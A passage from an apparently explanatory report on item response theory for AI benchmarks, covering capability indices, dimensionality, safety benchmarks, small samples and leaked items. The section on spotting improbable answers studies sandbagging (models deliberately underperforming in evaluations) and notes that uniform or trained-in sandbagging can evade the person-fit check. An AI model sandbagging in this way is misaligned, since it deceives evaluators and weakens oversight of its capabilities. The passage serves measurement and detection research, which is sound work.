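When a model's ECI is close to a benchmark's difficulty, one more point of ECI raises its expected score by about α/4, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. For a model at 162, the formula implies scores of about 79% on WeirdML and 97% on ARC-AGI, so only the WeirdML score would still have much room to rise. The same gain in ECI can therefore change performance a lot on one set of tasks and hardly at all on another.

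A difference of a few index points can correspond to a large difference in score on a hard benchmark. In data from Epoch AI, a version of GPT-5 nano with an index value of 138.8 scored 8% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, while a version of GPT-5 mini with a value of 142.0 scored 19%.

Points can also be converted into time. The highest value on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress among the leading models. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, or more than five months of progress. Epoch AI has also related the index to the length of the software tasks that models can complete.

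None of these conversions shows that a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Conversely, a highly specialized model can have a low index value and still be very capable in its own field. Epoch AI has built a separate index for hacking from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks.

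### Difficulty measured in human time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, gave the scale a more concrete unit, the time that people need for a task. They started from data collected by METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR had recorded how long people with relevant expertise took on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The method has four steps:

1. Record whether each model succeeded or failed on each task, from METR's set and from other benchmarks.
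2. Fit the two-parameter formula to all the results together, which gives every task a difficulty *b* on one scale.
3. Using METR's tasks, fit a straight line between *b* and the logarithm of human time.
4. Use the line to predict human times for the other tasks from their difficulties.

Unlike Ho and colleagues, Liu and colleagues worked with individual tasks, and they had results for 51% of the cells in their response matrix. The line fitted well, with difficulty accounting for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. If a task of difficulty 0 takes a person 10 minutes, tasks of difficulty 1, 2 and 3 should take about 23, 51 and 115 minutes.

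Abilities can then be expressed in human time too. In this example, a model with an ability of 3 has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 115 minutes. For an 80% chance, the task must be easier by ln(4)/*a*, or 0.92 units if *a* = 1.5, which reduces the time to about 54 minutes. Liu and colleagues found a similar drop for the best models they tested, from roughly two hours at a 50% chance to mostly under one hour at 80%.

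They checked the predictions on two benchmarks whose human times they had not used to fit the line. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the predicted times rose with the time bands that people had assigned. On CyBench, 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the time that people took to first solve the challenge. Predictions based on the share of models that solved a task were usually too short, and estimates from two language models that read the task descriptions were usually too long. But the CyBench predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation in human times, and the benchmark has just 40 tasks. These results are encouraging for hacking challenges but provide little evidence about other dangerous work, such as laboratory biology.

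Liu and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every six months. They present this as independent support for METR's finding of about seven months, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's tasks and human completion times to convert difficulty into time.

The method seems to tolerate results that are missing at random. When Liu and colleagues removed a random 70% of their results, the new difficulty estimates still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals. Kang's simulations showed that random gaps are the easy case, though, and evaluators don't choose at random which models to test on which tasks. Some tasks also depended on each other. For each machine-learning competition, Liu and colleagues counted a valid entry, an above-median result and a medal as three separate tasks, although a model can't win a medal without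 a valid entry. This breaks local independence and makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The choice of benchmarks can also change the ranking of models. Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's index ranked Gemini 3 Pro higher. Liu and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the mix of benchmarks.

### Benchmarks that no model does well on

Linking works worst for the hardest benchmarks, which matter most for predicting when models will acquire a dangerous skill. When every model scores near 0%, all the results lie on the flat lower part of the curve. A moderate difficulty with a steep slope then fits almost as well as an extreme difficulty with a shallow slope.

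Suppose that a model with an index value of 160 scores 2% on a new benchmark, and no other model has taken it. The formula gives

*D* = 160 + ln(0.98/0.02)/α = 160 + 3.9/α

The benchmark's difficulty is about 179 if it has the same slope as ARC-AGI and about 209 if it has the same slope as WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, they would score 50% in about 16 months in the first case and three and a half years in the second.

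Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason. A risk analyst who used those estimates without adjusting them would expect dangerous skills to arrive later than they will. The Bayesian version of the index can limit the problem because it uses other benchmarks to estimate which slopes are plausible, and it gives a range of difficulties rather than a single value. That range will still be wide when there are only a few scores near zero.

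Liu and colleagues avoided the problem on CyBench by leaving out every task that no model had solved, because they considered the difficulty estimates for those tasks unreliable. The 92% accuracy of their time predictions therefore applies only to hacking tasks that at least one model had solved.

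## Is there one ability or several?

Epoch AI's index and most other IRT scales give each language model a single ability score. This implies that a model that beats another at arithmetic will also tend to beat it at writing code, reading images and breaking into networks. Error in that assumption matters more for a harm estimate than for a leaderboard, because an attacker usually needs particular skills.

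### Counting the dimensions

The standard tests start from correlations. Suppose that 100 models take two coding benchmarks and two vision benchmarks. Scores correlate at 0.8 within each pair, but any coding score correlates with any vision score at only 0.2. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the four scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The amount each sum captures is its *eigenvalue*. Here the eigenvalues are 2.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2, or 55%, 35%, 5% and 5% of the total.

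The first component weights all four benchmarks equally, so it looks like general ability. The second contrasts coding with vision. The first component can therefore account for more than half the variance even when there are two nearly separate abilities. *Factor analysis* is similar, but it sets aside the variation specific to each benchmark and models only what the benchmarks share.

Because random data also produces components, *parallel analysis* generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables. With 100 models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first two random eigenvalues average about 1.2 and 1.1, so two components in the example would pass.

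Fit indices measure how closely a model with a given number of factors reproduces the correlations in the data. RMSEA, which the ATLAS paper used, measures misfit, and values below about 0.06 indicate a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a baseline in which the benchmarks are unrelated, and values above 0.95 indicate an acceptable fit. With question-level data, an analyst can also withhold some of the answers and check whether adding a second ability helps to predict them. This is a tougher test, because extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to the answers used to estimate them.

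### Several abilities in one formula

The multidimensional version of the two-parameter model is

*P* = σ(**a**·**θ** − *b*)

Here **θ** is a list of abilities and **a** a list of discriminations, one for each ability. The product **a**·**θ** means *a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ and so on, and *b* is the total at which the chance of success is 50%. (With one ability, this *b* equals the earlier difficulty multiplied by *a*.)

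This formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, which is doubtful for some harms. Epoch AI points out that a hacker has to find a vulnerability in a program and also design a way to exploit it. Suppose θ₁ is skill at finding vulnerabilities and θ₂ is skill at designing exploits, with both discriminations equal to 1 and *b* equal to 0. The formula then gives an 88% chance of success both to a model with abilities of 1 and 1 and to a model with abilities of 4 and −2. An alternative formula multiplies the chances of success at the separate steps, σ(θ₁) × σ(θ₂), and gives 53% for the first model and 12% for the second.

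The analyst also partly chooses the axes. Rotating the abilities and the discriminations together leaves **a**·**θ** unchanged, so "coding" and "vision" predict the same answers as "general ability" and "coding minus vision". An *exploratory* fit lets every item depend on every ability, and the analyst names the resulting axes afterwards. It can show that one dimension is too few, but not which skills exist. A *confirmatory* fit assigns items to named abilities in advance and tests whether that assignment fits the data.

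### How far one general factor goes

Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance, and its weights on the main benchmarks were all positive and fairly even. The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to *agentic* tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called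 it "Claudiness". Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the table with scores from similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

The article offers two explanations for the large first component. One deep ability may govern performance on all sorts of tasks, or the abilities may be unrelated and developers may improve them all at once because customers want models that do everything. Both would produce high correlations, especially in a sample that covers several years, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

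Which explanation is right matters for harm estimates. If models have a single underlying ability, dangerous skills would improve with it, whether or not anyone trained for them. If abilities are unrelated, a dangerous skill will improve only when developers train for it or for something close to it, and its correlation with other skills in past models might not hold in new ones.

Results from the same data also show specialization. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, Ho and colleagues' one-ability formula predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which requires images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers have different priorities. The formula otherwise predicted well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation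 in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each index keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, those five points could raise an expected score from 50% to 74%. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude were above their general index in software. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general index. These indices can't show that one field is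 advancing faster than another in the long run, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace.

People tend to do very well on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single axis can rank people and models correctly on both. A four-axis Bayesian version of the index, which separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests, predicts left-out scores better than one axis does. But adding axes requires more data than exists. Only about 6% of the four-axis version's table is filled in, and repeated runs settled on different axes until the analysts added assumptions, for instance that experts are at least as good as average people at everything.

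### A second dimension can be a habit

Not every extra dimension is a skill. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their formula places every model and every item on a two-dimensional map:

*P* = σ(θ + *e* − distance)

Here *e* is how easy the item is. A model does better on items near it on the map than its overall ability would suggest.

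Items from the same task often split into groups on the map according to their correct answers. In Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles, one model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another model did the reverse. Both would score about 50%, and an analyst might mistake their opposite results for complementary skills.

Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost depending on which answer was correct. Two models had almost the same total, 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other was wrong. Removing the estimated effect of which answer was correct from the scores moved the first model from 396th place to 814th and the second from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

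It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better. In a separate test with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on the option letter with rankings based on the full text of the options. Adjusting for letter effects lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88. Some real differences between models seem to remain, because the map still helped predict hidden answers after the formula accounted for the task and the correct answer.

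### When the right answer is the safe one

On a mathematics test, a higher θ means that a model can solve harder problems. Many safety benchmarks count a refusal as the correct answer, so a higher θ means that the model refuses more. The most "difficult" items are the harmful requests that only the strictest models refuse. A model that refused everything would have no finite θ, just like a model that solved every item on a mathematics test. "Ability" here is a tendency that a developer can change with further training or different instructions, and it may be a poor measure of what the model could do if it complied.

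*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in August 2026 by two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest study of this kind. The researchers gave 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks to 192 models, collecting one answer per item from each model. Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests. Health-ORSC covers health questions in which harm depends on context, and TruthfulQA rewards truthful answers. OR-Bench-Hard tests for *over-refusal* by rewarding models that answer harmless requests that look dangerous.

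The researchers dropped items on which all models got the same result and fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately. This gave eight abilities for each of the 134 models with complete scores, and they applied factor analysis to these abilities.

| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | Poor (RMSEA 0.32) |
| Two | 69% | Below the usual standard (CFI 0.88) |
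| Three | 77% | Acceptable by CFI (0.97) |

The study calls the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm but at 0.01 with truthfulness, so we can predict almost nothing about how truthful a model is from how strictly it refuses.

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89, but their correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, are between −0.67 and −0.77. A plain average of the eight benchmarks therefore counts refusal several times and then cancels part of it out. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, 25 random items recovered the models' overall ranking with a correlation of 0.82, up from 0.65. Reversing the scores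 makes the average more coherent, but it also raises a model's average for refusing harmless requests.

There is strong evidence against a single safety ability, but not for exactly three. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and RMSEA never indicated a close fit. When the researchers fitted the multidimensional formula directly to the individual answers, adding a second ability improved predictions for held-out models more than twice as much as adding a third, and two abilities scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Only two benchmarks define the truthfulness factor, and one of them, Do-Not-Answer, tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The other, TruthfulQA, has a noisy automatic scorer, and its verdict changed on a median of 25% of the items when the researchers repeated the test on the same models. The researchers describe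 the factor names as summaries, not validated traits.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), by the non-profit research institute Ai2, fitted the multidimensional formula to 100 open-weight models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 safety and reasoning benchmarks. Ai2 did not specify what each benchmark was supposed to measure, and two main dimensions emerged, reasoning and safety. The sign of an axis is arbitrary, so the table reverses Ai2's safety axis to make positive numbers go with safer answers.

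| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Correct answers to knowledge questions | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Answering without relying on stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Not supplying hazardous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

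The WMDP result supports using a general score for at least one kind of harm estimate. Models that reasoned better also knew more about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, and their scores on the safety axis made no significant difference. But WMDP tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and developers had released all 100 models by March 2025. Ai2 also warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

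A single benchmark can mix several tendencies too. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench items. Some items are direct requests, some place the request in a longer context, and some ask for copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them. The best formula with one ability gave the actual answers a typical probability of 72%, and a formula with a separate ability for each type of item gave them 77%. Exploratory fits with two to ten abilities all reached about 75%, so the data reject a single ability but don't determine how many there are.

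The copyright items accounted for much of this. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on what it memorized in training. Without those items, adding a second ability raised the typical probability only from 74.6% to 75.7%.

Combining different tendencies in one score can also make items look biased. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated refusal ability and found 13 items on which the developer still made a difference. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning*. When the researchers matched models on a separate ability for each type of item, the developer made a difference on only one item. Models with the same single score had probably differed in these separate abilities, although using separate scores can also hide real differences between developers.

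These results limit how researchers can validate a safety scale. Hofmann and colleagues tested their capability estimates by predicting results on a second benchmark for the same skill. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that this check makes little sense for safety benchmarks, because they cover different harms and don't measure a common competence.

### Spotting improbable answers

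A *person-fit* statistic checks whether a model's pattern of answers is plausible at its estimated ability. The usual one starts from the log-likelihood of the answers at that ability:

*l* = Σ[*x* ln *P* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *P*)]

Subtracting the expected value of *l* and dividing by its standard deviation gives *l_z*, which is near zero for an ordinary pattern and strongly negative for an improbable one.

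In the five-item example from the comparison with percent correct, *l_z* is 1.0 for model A and −3.1 for model B, whose answers were improbable. A real test needs far more than five items, but the calculation is the same.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether this statistic can reveal *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing differently in an evaluation. The researchers instructed models to answer all or some of 196 HarmBench items more cautiously than usual. They flagged any run with an *l_z* below −0.87, a cutoff that also flags 10% of ordinary models.

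When the models changed their behavior selectively, the person-fit test flagged 57 of 61 runs overall and at least 80% of the runs in every version of the experiment. When they changed it on every item, the test flagged only 11 of 31, because a model that changes uniformly looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing a model's new ability estimate with an old one caught most of the runs that the test missed.

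A 10% false-alarm rate is high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 sandbag selectively and the test flags 9 of them. It will also flag about 99 of the 990 that don't, so only about one in twelve flagged models will be sandbagging. The test is therefore better suited to choosing which models to examine further than to proving that a model sandbags.

The experiment also concerned refusals by models that were following an instruction. A model that had learned in training to hide its skill at a dangerous task might leave a different pattern, and the researchers say such models could be harder to catch. Specialization can also produce a low *l_z*. If an analyst fits a single ability to a test that needs two, a model that is strong in one and weak in the other will fail "easy" items and solve "hard" ones, so its *l_z* will be low even though it is not hiding any skill.

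### The same items in another language

Translating an item can also change its properties. Dhar and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in 11 languages and knowledge questions in 7. They fitted the formulas to each language separately and compared the item parameters.

Item difficulty carried over moderately well between languages. On the arithmetic problems, the rank correlation between item difficulties in two languages averaged about 0.5. For discrimination, the average was only about 0.1, so an item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Swahili. Estimation error does not seem to be the main reason for this low correlation, because discriminations agreed well when the researchers fitted them separately to two halves of the models within one language.

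A language can be harder overall because models are less proficient in it, even if no item is flawed. To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues aligned each language's scale with the English one, using the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks. They then tested whether the remaining items had shifted in difficulty. On average, 48% of the arithmetic items and 32% of the knowledge items had shifted significantly, as had 69% of the knowledge items in Swahili. Among the shifted items, the typical change would move a 50% chance of success by about 38 percentage points.

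Model rankings carried over between languages better than individual items did. The researchers used the one-parameter formula to choose half the items in one language, then ranked models by their accuracy on the same items in another language. These rankings were close to those from the full test in the second language, with a median correlation of 0.95 for arithmetic and 0.88 for knowledge. Adding discrimination to the formula reduced the knowledge correlation to 0.78. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent across languages. But a harm estimate calibrated on English tasks needs a separate check before anyone applies it to attackers who work in another language.

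### General scores and particular harms

Suppose a general benchmark depends only on general ability θ₁, with *a*₁ = 1.5 and *b* = 1.5, and a harmful task depends mostly on a specialist skill θ₂, with *a*₁ = 0.3, *a*₂ = 1.5 and *b* = 1.5.

| Model | General ability θ₁ | Specialist skill θ₂ | General benchmark | Harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 0 | 50% | 23% |
| New general model | 2 | 0 | 82% | 29% |
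| New specialist model | 1 | 2 | 50% | 86% |

An analyst who relied on the general benchmark would worry about the wrong model. The general model's score rises by 32 percentage points, but its chance of completing the harmful task rises by only 6 points. The specialist model's chance of completing the task nearly quadruples with no change in its general benchmark score.

A general ability score could overstate a model's ability in dangerous biology if the developer removed that material from its training data while improving everything else. It could also understate a modest model's hacking ability if someone had trained the model intensively on hacking. A general score also doesn't account for refusals, so two equally capable models could differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

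A general index may contain little direct evidence about a specific ability such as hacking. The general index's pool of benchmarks includes almost none on cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI, which had to add 34 to build its cyber index. A model's general index value is therefore evidence of its hacking ability only to the extent that hacking ability has correlated with mathematics, coding and the other tested abilities in earlier models.

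A specialist scale gives noisier estimates than a general one because it rests on fewer items and fewer models. Epoch AI requires results on only two benchmarks in the field to publish a model's mathematics or software index, but four for the general index. If a specialist skill has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, a precise general estimate may predict the skill better than a noisy direct one. The WMDP results suggest that this was true of hazardous knowledge among models released by early 2025. Past correlations are a much weaker guide to skills that developers train separately or deliberately suppress, so direct tests of those skills are worth using despite their wider error bars.

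## Can the estimates be trusted when few models are tested?

Human tests usually have many test-takers and few questions. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) examined 504 sets of item responses, excluding sets with fewer than 500 people. The medians were about 1,410 people and 19 items per set. Language model benchmarks instead test few models on many questions. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had only three answers for each item parameter they estimated.

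Adding items barely improves the estimates of the item parameters, because each item's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from its own column of the matrix. The table gives the approximate standard error of an item's difficulty under the one-parameter formula. The approximation assumes that abilities follow a standard normal distribution and are already known.

| Test-takers | Average item (*b* = 0) | Hard item (*b* = 3) |
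|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| 48 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 1,410 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The errors are larger for hard items because few models have a roughly even chance of solving them. These items are also the most likely to show that a model has acquired a dangerous skill.

### Why discrimination can run to infinity

Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. Suppose that four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and that the two weaker ones fail an item while the two stronger ones solve it. If the item's difficulty is 0, the probability of these four answers is 26% when *a* = 1, 48% when *a* = 2, 85% when *a* = 5 and 99% when *a* = 10. A larger *a* always fits better, because it brings the curve closer to a vertical step between the weaker and stronger models. Maximum likelihood therefore gives no finite estimate of *a*. The difficulty is uncertain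 too, since a step anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 would fit.

An ordinary item can produce this pattern by luck. If 12 models with abilities spread along a bell curve answer an item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, there is about a 9% chance that no finite estimate exists. With 24 models, the chance is about one in 400. But even a finite discrimination estimate can be badly wrong, and an analyst who picks the items with the highest estimates will tend to pick the ones with the largest upward errors.

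*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured this effect with a split-half check. The researchers randomly divided the models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter formula to each, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept on average 28% of their discrimination on the refusal benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors on the item parameters, these figures rose to 68% and 76%. The priors hardly changed the estimates for most other items.

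Priors help a great deal, but a short test made of the "best" items will still look more precise than it is. If the true discriminations are 68% of the fitted ones, the standard error for a model at the items' difficulty is about 1.5 times the reported value, and if they are 28%, it is about 3.6 times.

Selecting items with formulas that have more parameters can also distort rankings. Dhar and colleagues used their selected halves of the multiple-choice knowledge questions to rank models left out of the calibration. The median rank correlation with the full set was 1.00 for halves selected with the one-parameter formula, 0.83 with the two-parameter formula and 0.69 with the three-parameter formula.

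If the analyst keeps all the items, random errors in their estimated difficulties largely cancel. If those errors are independent, an error of 0.32 per item adds only about 0.32/√500, or 0.014, to the standard error of an ability estimated from 500 items. An analyst can therefore rank models with data from far fewer models than claims about particular items would require.

### What simulations of small samples found

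The July 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues is the most extensive test of these problems. The true abilities of real models are unknown, so the researchers generated artificial response matrices under three IRT formulas, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They fitted the matrices with marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), variational inference and a neural estimator like the one Zhou and colleagues built. Across 18,000 conditions, they checked how well each method recovered the rankings, the predicted performance and the item parameters.

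No tool worked well in every setting. The classical ones were sometimes infeasible on large benchmarks, and the faster ones gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or the ability distribution was unusual. The unreliable rankings are more worrying, because evaluators often assume that the models will be ranked correctly even if the item parameters are wrong.

The one-parameter formula can do much better under favorable conditions. *Model or Scaffold?* simulated leaderboards with 27 or 54 coding agents and 200 or 500 tasks. Each agent combines a language model with a *scaffold*, the program that supplies its tools, prompts and retries. The estimated task difficulties had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true values, and the estimated agent abilities had a correlation of 0.99. However, the simulation used the same kind of formula to generate and analyze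 the data, and that formula has no discriminations to estimate.

The fit can also be unstable when thousands of models are tested. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tried the standard software package mirt on six benchmarks that 2,211 models had taken. It failed to converge on four, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. Qu and colleagues attribute such failures to items that nearly every model solves or fails, and to items with nearly identical patterns of answers across models. Their own algorithm converged on all six benchmarks. In their simulations, the variational package py-irt was substantially less accurate than the other methods.

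How many models are enough therefore depends on the formula, the items and the intended use. Jiang and colleagues, who gave the warning about 30 test-takers, recommend that analysts simulate from their own fitted model. The check is simple:

1. Fit the formula to the real response matrix.
2. Treat the fitted abilities and item parameters as the truth, and generate artificial matrices of the same size.
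3. Refit each artificial matrix with the same software.
4. Compare the new estimates with the values that generated the data.

If the refitted discriminations hardly correlate with the original ones, the analyst should not use them to select or weight items. A high correlation is less conclusive, because the artificial data fit the formula perfectly and real answers may not. R-universe's *Monte Carlo Simulation-Based Sample-Size Planning for Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a package for planning such simulations. It can include several patterns of missing answers, such as those that arise when tests share only some items.

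When abilities are skewed or clustered, an analyst can estimate the shape of their distribution instead of assuming a bell curve. The R package *IRTest* offers several ways to do this, which can reduce bias in the parameter estimates, according to its documentation. But a few dozen models give only a rough idea of the shape, so it makes sense to report whether the conclusions change under different assumptions.

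MCMC needs its own checks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses three:

- The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares several chains of random steps, and a value near 1 means that they agree.
- The effective sample size shows how many independent draws the chains are worth.
- Divergent transitions are steps at which the numerical calculation broke down.

These diagnostics can show that the computer has not found the right answer to the statistical problem, but they cannot show that the formula is wrong. To check the formula, the same study counts how often a stronger model does worse than a weaker one on an item. Some reversals are normal, so the count is most useful when compared with the count in simulated data.

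### Related models and related items

The calculations so far treat every model as a separate test-taker, but developers release models in families that share training data and methods. Of the 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 36 were from Alibaba's Qwen family. When the researchers retested 16 of the models available online, two appeared to be the same model under different names.

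Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. If *N* test-takers come in groups of *m*, and answers within a group correlate at *r* after accounting for ability, they are worth about

*N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent test-takers. With families of 12 and a correlation of 0.3, 192 models are worth only about 45. The errors also stop canceling between items. If a large family has a blind spot in chemistry, all the chemistry items will look harder than they are for other models, and a new model without the blind spot will get too high an ability estimate.

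In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) calculate standard errors for item parameters by measuring how much each model's full set of answers contributes to the estimate. This method allows one model's answers to depend on each other but assumes that different models are independent, and they warn that related models can violate that assumption. An analyst could instead treat each family of related models as the unit, or repeatedly redraw whole families at random and refit. Either approach gives only a rough answer when a few developers supply most of the models. An analyst could also test the calibration on a family that was left out of it.

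Items also come in families, such as questions about one document or hacking tasks that need the same trick, and the same rule of thumb applies. If 40 tasks come in groups of five and the leftover correlation within a group is 0.4, they provide about as much evidence as 15 independent tasks, and the true standard error of ability is about 1.6 times the reported one.

Psychometricians call such a group a *testlet* and can allow for the dependence by giving it a term of its own:

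*P* = σ(*a*(θ + γ − *b*))

Here γ is how much better or worse a model does on that group of items than expected from its general ability. Scoring the group as one item with partial credit is cruder but needs less data. Takayama and Shimizu's method treats each item as an independent unit when calculating the standard error of ability, and the analyst could adapt it by using groups of items as the units instead. All of these remedies require someone to record where the items came from and which skills they share.

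### Answers that change from run to run

Language models often generate text partly at random, so answers can differ from one run to the next. Turning off random sampling does not fully remove this variation. Qu and colleagues cite evidence that outputs can still vary when the prompt is identical, and that small typos or synonyms can change an answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used the least random setting, but the online models still did not reproduce their answers exactly.

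The usual standard error allows for some luck, because its formula treats each answer as a random draw that is correct with probability *P*. If a model attempts an item *r* times and succeeds *k* times, the item's contribution to the likelihood is proportional to *Pᵏ*(1 − *P*)*ʳ*⁻*ᵏ*. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* also uses this *binomial likelihood* for repeated answers.

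But repeating items adds less information than adding new ones if a model tends to give the same answer each time. Suppose that a model takes 40 items five times each and the standard error from one run is 0.21. Applying the binomial formula to all 200 answers, as if they came from separate items, reduces it to about 0.09. If all five runs gave identical answers, the last four added no information and the standard error should still be 0.21. Takayama and Shimizu avoid this mistake when estimating ability by treating all the answers to one item as a single cluster. They also point out that repeated queries do not create new test-takers, so the item parameter estimates are still limited by the number of models.

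A model's internal probabilities can sometimes replace repeated runs. If a model assigns 80% to the correct option of a multiple-choice question, Takayama and Shimizu enter 0.8 instead of 1. They maximize the same expression as for an ordinary log-likelihood, but the score *x* can be any number from 0 to 1. In their simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the estimates of the item parameters more efficiently than adding models with right-or-wrong answers. Adding right-or-wrong answers to an already precise set of probabilities could make the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier answers the same weight as the probabilities.

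Real probabilities may not be as good as simulated ones. In *The Masked Advantage*, right-or-wrong scores predicted results on questions held back from the fit better than option probabilities did. The study suggests that the option probabilities were noisy and poorly calibrated. Many developers don't publish these probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single probability to report. Takayama and Shimizu combined results from two public leaderboards and found systematic shifts in ability between the two testing procedures. For a long hacking task, repeated attempts are more practical than option probabilities.

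Ability estimates can vary between test runs by more than their error bars imply. *Model or Scaffold?* analyzed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified and found a median standard error of only 0.14 for ability. It then predicted the ability for each of 24 held-out runs from other runs with the same model and scaffold names. The 95% intervals contained the held-out run's ability only 58% of the time. Runs with the same names can differ in scaffold version or number of attempts, so evaluators need to record these details as well as repeat the runs.

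Simple recording errors can distort the estimates more than any of this. Two other runs had files that contradicted their reported scores. One had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed. Including these two runs would have raised the estimated variance between particular pairings of model and scaffold from 0.29 to 1.67. Comparing each row's total with the published score catches such errors before fitting.

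### Leaked items

If test questions and their answers were in a model's training data, the model may solve them from memory. A model with a true ability of 1 should solve half the items on a test where every item has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1. If a fifth of the items leaked and the model solves all of those, its expected score rises to 60% and its estimated ability to 1.27. On 40 items, this bias of 0.27 is a little larger than the standard error. On 1,000 items, it is about six times the standard error, because a longer test reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

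Test items that leak into training data can also corrupt the calibration. If every model was trained on an item, the item will look easy, and the estimates will unfairly penalize a new model that was not trained on it. If only the newest models were trained on it, and they are also the strongest, the item will appear to discriminate very well between strong and weak models, and the two-parameter formula will give it extra weight.

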